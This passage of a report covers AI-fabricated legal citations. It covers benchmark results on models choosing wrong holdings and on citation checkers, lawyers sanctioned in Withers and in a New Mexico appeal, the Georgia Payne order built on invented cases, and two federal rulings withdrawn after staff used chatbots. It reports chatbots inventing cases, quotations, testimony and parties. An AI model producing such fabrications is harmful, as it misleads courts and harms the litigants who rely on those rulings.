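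Demir tested newer models for a related weakness, picking a wrong answer when the right one is missing. He used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding had been blanked out, and the models had to pick the right holding from a list. For 1,670 passages, he replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case. Every list included the option "none of these". When no holding was right, the six generative models still picked one in 38% to 86% of passages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the older GPT-4o-mini did worst.

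This was a multiple-choice test of mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so it cannot be compared directly with the 17–33% figure, and stronger models might do better. But a lawyer looking for support for a weak argument often faces the same problem as in the test, because the supporting case may not exist. Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages where the right one was not on the list. It also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list, compared with less than 8% for every generative model.

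### Automatic citation checking

Software might catch invented cases before a judge has to. Liu and colleagues built a test of such software from 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were language models' statements about what a case had decided, and most were wrong. The checking programs could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and could take up to 30 steps to check each text.

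A citation-checking program can miss false citations or flag genuine ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code software, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the test set were false, far more than in most real filings.

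All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 83% of the statements that misrepresented a case, but only 53% of the wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the page numbers. Missing data also causes false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup could not find, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 66% false and GPT-5 labelled 25% false.

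### Two filings from 2026

Avianca's lawyers had checked their opponent's citations, but neither side did so in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi contract dispute. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. The city's briefs cited four cases that did not exist, and his cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find them. In December 2025, her *Order to Show Cause* (US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) required all four lawyers to explain why she should not punish them. They told her they first learned of the false cases from this order.

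On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used an AI tool without checking its output, and a local lawyer had signed the brief without reviewing it or knowing that a colleague had used AI. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted Withers's brief with a program called First Drafts, said she did not know that AI could invent cases. The *Sanctions Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi rejects this explanation because so many lawyers had already got into trouble in the same way.

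Aycock cancelled the trial planned for March 2026, and in June she removed all four lawyers from the case, leaving both clients without their legal teams. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years and imposed $8,000 in fines, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). She fined Wilson $3,500 and each local lawyer $1,000, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. If the judge had not looked up the invented cases either, they could have ended up in her ruling, as invented citations did in the Georgia murder appeal *Payne v. State*.

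In New Mexico, the lawyer Stephen Aarons filed a brief containing police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, was appealing against a life sentence for the murder of his children's mother. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Some of the false testimony apparently described the clothes the killer was wearing. NetForLawyers, a company that trains lawyers, says that the state's Supreme Court discovered the false material and that ChatGPT also attributed invented testimony to a real witness.

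Invented testimony is harder to catch than an invented case, because a reader has to check it against the trial record. The danger is greatest on appeal, where the judges rely on the lawyers to point them to the right pages. In September 2026 the court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for discipline. He called it an honest mistake. Sandoval now has a public defender, and his appeal is still pending.

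Prosecutors make such mistakes too. In January 2026 a California court ordered a prosecutor to explain a filing that, according to Charlotin's entry, contained an invented case and misstated the law.

### Whether sanctions deter other lawyers

Some judges have concluded that small penalties do not work. In Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco removed three Butler Snow lawyers from a case after they filed five citations invented by ChatGPT. She wrote that fabricating legal authority called for much more accountability than "reprimands and modest fines", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. In December 2025, Judge Aycock sanctioned another Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended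 two immigration lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The number of cases has still kept rising, but this is limited evidence against deterrence. Charlotin counts only the filings that courts catch, and nobody knows how many lawyers use chatbots and check the results properly. If chatbot use is growing fast and judges are looking harder, the count could rise even while the average lawyer becomes more careful.

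Wilson's case is more direct evidence. In March 2026, two months after she apologised to Aycock in person, she filed two documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Being caught and having to explain herself at a hearing had not been enough to make her check her citations. The case does not show that a two-year ban fails to deter, because Aycock had not yet announced that penalty.

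Heavy penalties are also still unusual. Of the 50 January entries in Charlotin's list, 21 ended in a warning, sometimes with a further order. He lists a sum of money for only three, the largest $7,000. Many of the people involved had no lawyer, which may explain some of the leniency. For a lawyer under time pressure, the likely penalty for an unchecked citation is therefore still light, unless the case comes before a judge like Aycock or Manasco.

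Courts reward candour after they find a false citation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Aycock's, said in a 2026 case that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. That gives lawyers a reason to confess once they are caught, but not to disclose their chatbot use beforehand.

Liu and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties can solve the problem for people without lawyers, who often do not know that chatbots invent cases and cannot afford a commercial database. Some US providers charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers the courts of every province, so a tribunal there could fairly tell a litigant that checking a citation took only a simple search.

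## Invented citations copied into a court order: the Georgia murder appeal

In Georgia, a prosecutor's unchecked citations got further than those of the Mississippi lawyers and ended up in a court order. The prosecutor used AI software to draft the order, which denied a convicted murderer a new trial, and the trial judge signed it. Apparently neither of them looked up the cases. The record contains no sign that the judge herself used a chatbot.

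### A murder conviction and a disputed defence

In May 2019 Hannah Payne, then 21, saw Kenneth Herring's pickup truck hit another vehicle near Atlanta and drive off. She called 911, ignored instructions to stay where she was, followed him for about a mile, blocked his truck and killed him. A jury convicted her of murder in December 2023, and she is serving life in prison plus 13 years.

Payne asked the trial court for a new trial, saying her lawyer had defended her badly. Her new lawyers argue that he did not know he could present the shooting as part of a citizen's arrest or as the defence of other drivers, according to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026). Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, argued for the State that neither defence was available. Much of this dispute is about what the law allows, so a false precedent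 could affect the court's decision.

### From the brief to the order

The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026) gives the fullest account of the citations. Leslie used AI software, which the court does not name, to draft the State's briefs against a new trial, and then used it for a proposed order denying Payne's motion. She did not verify the citations it supplied for the briefs or the order.

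Leslie emailed the draft to the judge, Jewel Scott, and to the court's staff attorney, who acknowledged receiving it. Scott had heard the motion on 6 August 2025 and denied it on 12 September, according to The Initial Report's *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026). Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared Leslie's 37-page draft with the 33-page signed order and found the same number of citations in both. Someone may therefore have edited the text without opening the cases it cited.

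The Supreme Court first identified nine citations in the order as invented or misattributed. Leslie then identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs. One of them, *Bryant v. State*, is also in the order and appears not to exist. The justices themselves found that the brief and the order both cite a real case, *Hamm v. State*, for a point it does not support. The order therefore contains at least eleven bad citations.

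On 16 December 2025, three months after winning, Leslie filed the State's brief in Payne's appeal. She later withdrew nine authorities from that brief too, for the same kinds of error, including invented quotations.

### The exchange at oral argument

The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 18 March 2026. After both sides had finished, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the trial court's order cited at least five cases that did not exist. He said that at least five more citations did not support the points made, and that three of the quotations were invented. He asked whether her draft had included them. She said she did not believe so, and added, "I did prepare an order. That order was revised."

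Peterson replied that the same nonexistent cases were in her own brief. Leslie said she was not aware of that and offered to look into it. The order had indeed become shorter, but her answer implied that the false citations had come from someone else, possibly the judge's office.

Two days later the court ordered the State to explain the nine citations and to hand over the proposed order and all its communications with the trial court about it. On 27 March Leslie filed an affidavit admitting that she had used AI without verifying the results. She apologised and said that she had practised for 22 years without being disciplined. According to Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026), she also maintained that the State's arguments did not depend solely on the false authorities. She may be right, but the Supreme Court did not decide the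 point.

The stored draft and email made it possible to test her first answer, but the record was incomplete. Payne's lawyers learned from a news article that the district attorney, Tasha Mosley, had apologised to the trial court, but the State had not produced any such message. When asked, Mosley wrote that she had apologised without discussing the facts of the case. *Appellant's Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (Fleischman and Steel, 2026) asked the court to make the State produce every communication, whether or not the State considered it substantive. The court agreed and told the State to hand over any written apology.

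### What the Supreme Court ordered

On 5 May 2026, the court barred Leslie from practising before it for six months. Before she can petition for reinstatement, she must complete 12 hours of training beyond the usual requirement, in ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI in the legal system. The ban applies only to the Supreme Court, although the false citations began in a trial court. The justices left any wider discipline to bodies such as the State Bar and the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates complaints against judges. They did not penalise Judge Scott.

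The court also admonished Leslie and the Clayton County District Attorney's Office. Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, dissented from the rebuke to the office. She accepted that Mosley's name was on the briefs and that Mosley was ultimately responsible for her staff, but thought district attorneys must be able to trust their staff. Mosley had also apologised, punished Leslie and promised new policies. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie had filed the documents on the office's behalf. The majority has the better argument if the aim is to get offices to check work before filing it. Mosley's apology does not show that anyone other than Leslie was supposed to read the citations.

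The court vacated the order and sent Payne's motion back to the trial court. The new order may not contain invented or misattributed citations, and neither side's lawyers may draft it. The justices did not require a new hearing or decide whether Payne's first lawyer had failed her. Scott can deny the motion again if the new order's citations are genuine.

*Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, complaining that "my client is going to spend more time in prison because of it". The delay will have kept her in prison longer only if she eventually wins, but she bears that risk even though the State's lawyer made the mistake.

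As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a new order from Scott or of Leslie's reinstatement. Her six months had ended in early November.

### Shahid v. Esaam

The same thing had happened in a Georgia divorce a year earlier. Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after notifying her of the case by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown. She had moved to Texas, and she later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request with seven citations, none of which appears to be real. The trial court refused to reopen the case in an order that relied on two of them.

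On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two nonexistent cases, and Lynch did not address them. Her brief cited 15 cases, of which seven did not exist and four had nothing to do with her argument, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). She used one of the invented cases to ask for her client's legal fees. The court vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined her $2,500, the most it could.

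Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge got the facts right, because it presumes that judges follow the law. The court held that Shahid had rebutted this presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictitious.

The judges noted that the order named Lynch as its preparer, but they made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the cases. They could only speculate that she had used AI for her brief. A court of appeals in Georgia does not settle disputed facts, and nobody here had produced the drafts or obtained an admission. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court got both the drafts and an admission by ordering the State to produce its records.

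### Whether an order with invented cases can stand

Both Georgia courts vacated the orders without considering whether genuine precedents would have led to the same result. The Andhra Pradesh High Court did consider that question in the Vijayawada land dispute, and it let the order stand.

*California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes an order that was upheld for a different reason. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a man sought shared custody of the dog Kyra after a break-up. The woman's lawyer cited two nonexistent precedents, one of which the woman had found in an online article. The man lost, and the court told his lawyer to draft the proposed order. She included both false cases without checking them. The appeals court agreed that relying on them was an error, but held that he could not complain about an order his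 own lawyer had drafted.

This rule gives lawyers a strong reason to check their drafts, but it also leaves in force an order that relies partly on invented cases. James Mixon, a managing attorney at another California appeals court, would reverse every decision based on fabricated authority, even if the error didn't change the outcome. In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026), he argues that a higher court cannot review reasoning that depends on cases that do not exist. His argument is convincing when the decision depends on the invented case, as it did in Shahid's divorce. It is less convincing when a judge cites one false case among thirty real ones, because new proceedings would take the parties more time and money and might not change the result.

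### How chatbot text becomes a ruling

Because lawyers often draft orders for state judges, a judge can issue a chatbot's text without using a chatbot or knowing that anyone else did. The lawyer copies a chatbot's answer into a brief, reuses the brief in a proposed order, and sends the order to the judge. If the judge agrees with the result and signs the order, the text becomes the court's own.

Leslie knew that software had supplied some of her cases. The order Scott signed names her as its author, so readers could see that one side had written it, but not that she had used AI. A rule like Colombia's, which requires judges to declare their own chatbot use, might not have helped, because Scott may not have used one.

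The citations can also look better supported than they are. A judge who finds the same case in the brief and the draft order, and hears no objection from the other side, may take this as confirmation, although both documents came from one unchecked source. The judge's signature then makes the citations look even more reliable. In the dog case, the woman's lawyer defended the false precedents on appeal. When the court demanded a copy of one, the lawyer said she had assumed that citations in the official record "had already been vetted". *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named after this process, in which fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

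The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) notes that Peterson himself had said false citations do relatively little harm "so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them". *Payne* is an example of what can happen when judges don't read those cases.

### Where a check would have stopped the citations

There were at least six points at which someone could have caught the errors before the Supreme Court did:

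1. Leslie could have looked up each case before filing her trial-court briefs. This would have kept the false citations out of every later document.
2. Her office could have had a second lawyer check the briefs. Leslie promised such a review only after the hearing.
3. Payne's lawyers could have read the cases cited against them. Fleischman apologised to the justices for not doing so, and said that he sometimes does not read every case in an opponent's brief.
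4. The staff attorney who received the proposed order could have checked it, if that was part of the job.
5. Scott could have looked up the authorities before signing. This was the last chance to keep them out of a ruling.
6. Both sides could have reread the order while preparing the appeal. Payne's lawyers were challenging it, and Leslie was defending it.

Each person could assume that somebody else had checked the citations, and in a 33-page order the temptation is considerable.

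An objection from opposing counsel does not always stop a judge from relying on an invented case. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California Court of Appeal case, a mother wanted a protective order for her son against his father. The father's lawyer filed a brief with invented case law, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the trial court. The judge relied on a nonexistent case anyway, and the appeals court reversed the ruling. The judge is therefore the most important check, since the other checks work only if the judge acts on the errors they reveal.

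### Proposed orders after the ruling

The Supreme Court strongly encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that lawyers may have used AI to write them. It did not require judges to look up every citation or require lawyers to disclose AI use.

Five weeks later, the Court of Appeals of Georgia dealt with another such order, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted the order, which misquoted cases and cited at least one invented case. The appeals court called it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors. It overturned the order and held that the school district was immune from some claims by Black former principals who alleged race discrimination (Elletson, 2026, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*).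 The trial judge had almost certainly signed the order before *Payne*, so the case does not show that judges ignored the Supreme Court's advice.

Some trial judges have since gone further than that advice. In July 2026, Judge David Emadi of Fulton County issued a standing order that expressly covers proposed orders. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) requires lawyers who use AI to name the tool and swear that every citation exists and supports the point made. The oath would have forced Leslie to check her cases or risk perjury. But it applies only to people who use AI, so a lawyer who hides the use, or does not know that a colleague used it, can still send the judge an AI-assisted draft without warning.

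## Two US federal rulings withdrawn after staff used chatbots

In July 2025 two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, withdrew rulings containing errors that had come from their own chambers, not from a prosecutor as in *Payne*. Neither judge said publicly that a staff member had used a chatbot until a senator asked, almost three months later.

### The Mississippi restraining order

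The Mississippi case is about House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. The law bars these institutions from requiring diversity training and from giving preference by race or sex in hiring, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. A school that repeatedly violates the law can lose its state funding. Teachers, professors, students and parents sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague and violated freedom of speech.

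On Sunday 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hear both sides properly. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It listed two state education officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles. It attributed four quotations to House Bill 1193 that do not appear in the bill. It also cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the record.

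Two of the false quotations are "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating". President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training defined both terms. A language model prompted about an anti-DEI law could easily produce wording from that better-known order instead of from Mississippi's law. This is a guess, because nobody has published the prompts or the output.

According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order also misstated the evidence by stating, without support, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel DEI programmes. To get a restraining order, plaintiffs must show immediate harm that a court could not repair later. Three cancelled programmes would be good evidence of harm, so this error could have affected the result.

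### The replacement order

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not oppose a correction. Wingate replaced the order the next day. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although he had signed and dated it 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The original disappeared from the docket, the court's public list of filings in the case.

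The replacement also contained an invented citation. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that the replacement cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which they could not find. They repeatedly asked Wingate whether he or his staff had used AI, and he did not respond.

The state asked him to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded. He refused on 1 August, called the errors clerical and wrote, "No further explanation is warranted." He relied on Rule 60(a), which lets a federal judge correct clerical mistakes and oversights in a ruling. He also noted that neither side had asked him to lift or change the restraining order.

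That point is reasonable about the outcome, since the corrected order still blocked the law. But judges normally use Rule 60(a) to fix slips such as a wrong date or sum. Wingate had removed parties, quotations from the statute and pieces of evidence that were part of his stated reasons for blocking the law. Later in August he issued a preliminary injunction to keep parts of the law on hold until his final ruling.

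Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a lawyer cannot demand that a judge explain such errors, the way a judge can when a lawyer files them. She thought the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeals court insisted.

### The CorMedix opinion

On 23 July, the day Wingate replaced his order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. In the opinion, issued on 30 June, he had denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case. Their lawyers had sent him a letter listing mistakes in it the day before he withdrew it. Grassley (2025), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later summarised that letter in one of his own.

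The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that the cited sources did not contain, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". An invented company statement was especially damaging because the lawsuit was about what the company had told its investors. The opinion also quoted words that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it said that judges had refused to dismiss earlier cases that they had in fact dismissed. Those errors made the precedents look more helpful than they were to the investors, who had won the ruling.

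The defence letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals had the opinion removed from the docket the next day, with a note that it had been "entered in error" and a new one would follow. By early August, Reuters had reported, citing an anonymous source, that a temporary assistant had used an AI platform. On 19 August Neals issued the new opinion and again refused to dismiss the case. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not give the reason for the errors.

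Both withdrawn rulings are still available to the public because the parties filed copies. The CorMedix defendants attached the opinion to their letter of complaint, and Mississippi's lawyers attached the restraining order to a later motion. The clerks' offices also keep copies under their record-retention rules, but readers of the docket cannot open those.

### Grassley's questions and the judges' answers

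Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. His letter to Wingate listed the ruling's false parties, quotations, facts and declarations (Grassley, 2025). He asked Neals eight questions, including which AI tools the judge's staff had used and how, whether they had entered confidential information, what had caused each error, and why the original ruling was no longer public. He wanted answers within a week.

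The judges replied two weeks later through Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public information from the docket. Both judges said that the chatbot had received no confidential information and that, in each case, an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review, which included citation-checking software.

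The two letters share whole sentences. Each judge wrote that his ruling was "a draft that should have never been docketed". Each also said he had removed it so that people without lawyers would not cite it, and added a nearly identical footnote about the AI built into the citation checker. The judges, or whoever advised them, apparently worked from a common text, so the matching accounts are weak evidence that a misplaced draft explains both cases.

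Wingate's account fits the facts less well. A docket lists the parties, so a program that only summarised it should not have added eleven plaintiffs. Posting the wrong draft also does not explain why *Cousins* was still in the replacement. Either nobody checked the citations in that version, or the check failed. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although Vance and Bose had published their doubts about it almost three months earlier.

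He also explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the judgment. But citing a nonexistent precedent is an error in the legal reasoning, whatever caused it.

Neither judge said who had put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it. They also did not release the prompts or the chatbot's answers, so outsiders cannot tell which errors came from the chatbot. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because *Mata v. Avianca* was two years old by then and he had already told his staff not to use such tools for research or drafting.

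Grassley had complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, and Neals corrected him by pointing to the footnote. The correspondence contains other mistakes. Wingate twice gave the Mississippi case a 2021 number, though it began in 2025, and Grassley misidentified Wingate as the CorMedix judge in a footnote to his letter to Neals. These look like ordinary slips, and anyone can find them because the letters are public.

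The legal news site Above the Law wrote that both judges had damaged their credibility by calling the errors clerical, but had probably meant to protect their junior staff. That may be right about the motive, though the only explanation in Neals's docket note was that the opinion was "entered in error". Neals could have disclosed the use of a chatbot and still protected an intern from publicity by withholding the name. In their letters to Conrad, both judges disclosed chatbot use without naming the staff involved.

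Perplexity told the technology news site FedScoop that its own tests that day had found its answers 1.84% inaccurate, and that users should always check the work of their AI assistants. The company did not say in its statement what it counted as an inaccuracy. If the figure applied to individual factual claims, an order with a hundred of them would contain about two errors.

When Grassley published the letters on 23 October, he praised the judges for acknowledging their mistakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also quotes his demand for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies". In a Senate speech, he urged every federal judge and the judiciary's governing bodies to adopt formal measures, according to the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. His inquiry obtained explanations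 that the parties to the Mississippi case had failed to get, but it had no power to change either ruling.

### What the judges changed in their chambers

Neals put his ban in writing, having previously given it only by word of mouth. His clerks and interns may not use generative AI to research or draft opinions and orders until the federal judiciary adopts a permanent policy. A written rule makes it harder for an intern to claim ignorance, but this intern had broken the unwritten rule, and nobody noticed before the opinion came out.

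Wingate announced no ban, but he now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Someone must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Above the Law called the printing wasteful and compared it to going back to bound reference books after the arrival of online research. A saved link would use less paper, but the printing requirement is still useful because it would expose a citation like *Cousins*, which can't be printed from Westlaw.

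The printouts would not have revealed most of the errors in the restraining order, which were about parties, evidence and the wording of a statute. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file, which may take as much time as the chatbot saved.

There is a good argument that a ban like Neals's is an overreaction. By his own account, the opinion did damage because it was issued without review, and a careful reader would have caught the false quotations whoever had written them. A ban also rules out legitimate help with summaries and wording, which the English guidance allows. It is hard to define, too. Neals himself distinguished drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools in which AI is now unavoidable, but an intern who types a question into a legal database and gets a written answer may not know which of the two they are doing.

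A ban also gives staff a reason to hide their chatbot use. An intern who used ChatGPT against the rules probably won't tell the judge which paragraphs need extra checking.

Interns are inexperienced and stay only briefly, so it is easier to teach them a ban than to teach them to judge which uses are safe. The ban also suits a judge who believes that research and drafting are part of deciding a case. But it works only if staff obey it. Wingate's second reader can catch an error even when nobody admits to using a chatbot, and is therefore the better safeguard if the reviews take place.

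### The judiciary's interim guidance

Federal judges had no national rule on AI use when the two rulings came out. Conrad had set up an AI task force of judges and court staff earlier in 2025. The task force sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July, eight days after the withdrawals and one day before Wingate refused to explain his errors.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised the guidance for Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme care with novel legal questions. It says users should review and independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and that both users and those who approve the use remain accountable for the work. It also encourages each court to consider which tasks its approved tools may be used for.

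On disclosure, it recommends only that users consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. A judge who considers this and decides to tell nobody has still followed the advice. Colombia's rules, by contrast, make disclosure compulsory.

Conrad's office described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions", meant to allow experimentation while the judiciary works out a permanent policy. Caution about fixed rules makes sense when the tools change every few months, but suggestions would probably have made little difference in these two cases. Neals already prohibited what his intern did. Both judges had review procedures, but their staff skipped them, and nothing in either chambers stopped an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket.

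The Administrative Office also told Grassley that it did not systematically track cases in which judges had acted over AI use in court filings. It publishes national figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Mississippi appealed against the August 2025 injunction. On 21 August 2026 the clerk of the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether a different judge should take over the case. At the hearing ten days later, Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether using false information from AI was a serious matter. McDuff agreed that it was, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

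One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The Colombian constitutional court faced much the same problem with Padilla, but it had his printed questions. The Fifth Circuit had only Wingate's letter to Conrad and relied on his explanation of how the errors arose.

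On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and directed the district's chief judge to reassign the case. In the opinion, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and confirmed that *Cousins* does not exist. Wingate's "corrected" order had therefore relied on an invented case for more than a year after reporters questioned it.

The panel also criticised the handling of the docket. Wingate had told Conrad that his staff had "maintained transparency" by noting that the order had been replaced. Smith described a backdated, unexplained replacement and an original that Wingate had kept from public view. Both descriptions can be true, because the docket recorded the replacement but not the reason for it. Smith wrote that the panel was "lucky" that the state had filed a copy. Without it, the judges would have had to rely on the state's description of the order, which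 was no longer in the public record.

Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so, and the panel found that this case met both. The first has three factors: whether the judge would struggle to put earlier views aside, whether reassigning the case would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work the parties would have to repeat. The second is whether an objective observer might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. Both tests are mainly about fairness, and a judge can be careless without being biased.

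Smith made a much stronger accusation. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. The false parties and quotations prove carelessness but are weak evidence of a political motive. Wingate had no obvious reason to invent a library association as a plaintiff, and the state was bound to notice.

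The chatbot's errors were only part of the case against the injunction. The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe were in the earlier restraining order, and the panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. According to the Star Herald, the state had argued that he misread the statute and skipped the analysis required for a challenge to a whole law. A ruling can be reversed for such mistakes whether or not anyone used AI.

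Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment. All three judges therefore supported assigning a new judge, but only two endorsed the criticism of Wingate. Haynes added in a three-sentence concurrence that teachers should remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work, sets out.

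The panel left the new judge to decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, with ten pages of instructions on how to read it. Meanwhile, Mississippi can enforce the whole law, as ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs may ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, but no rehearing had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

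### Why judges and lawyers face different consequences

The Fifth Circuit did not sanction Wingate, though he lost one case and received a harsh public rebuke. Judge Aycock had punished the lawyers in *Withers*, in the same state, far more severely.

Lawyers need permission from the courts and the state bars to practise, and they can lose it for misconduct. Federal judges such as Wingate and Neals hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution. Congress cannot cut their pay, and it can remove them only if the House of Representatives impeaches them and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. Judges are also generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings.

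These protections let judges rule against the government, as Wingate did when he blocked a state law, without fearing for their jobs. If officials could easily punish a judge for a badly sourced order, they could also punish one whose conclusions they disliked. Grassley nevertheless argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers, because their rulings bind people. A judge has to accept a lawyer's invented case before it affects anyone, but Wingate's order took effect as soon as he issued it.

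A milder procedure, set out in a 1980 law, lets anyone file a misconduct complaint with the chief judge of a federal circuit. A council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning him new cases, but cannot remove him from office. The chief judge may dismiss a complaint that is really about whether a ruling was correct. A complaint about an invented citation might fail for that reason, while one about backdating an order or hiding the original would be harder to dismiss. The process is largely confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone complained about either judge.

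The staff are less protected than the judges. Both judges said they had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's or intern's conduct, but neither said what that action was. A judge can dismiss a law clerk, and a law school can discipline a student. The person with the least authority may therefore face the most direct penalty, even though the judge was responsible for reviewing the draft.

How soon a higher court examines such an error also depends on the kind of ruling. A party can appeal against an injunction at once, which is how Wingate's conduct came before the Fifth Circuit. An appeal against a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit usually has to wait until the case is over. Neals withdrew his opinion before an appeals court had reviewed it, then wrote the new one himself and reached the same result.

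## Decisions annulled because the decider relied on a chatbot: Québec and Argentina

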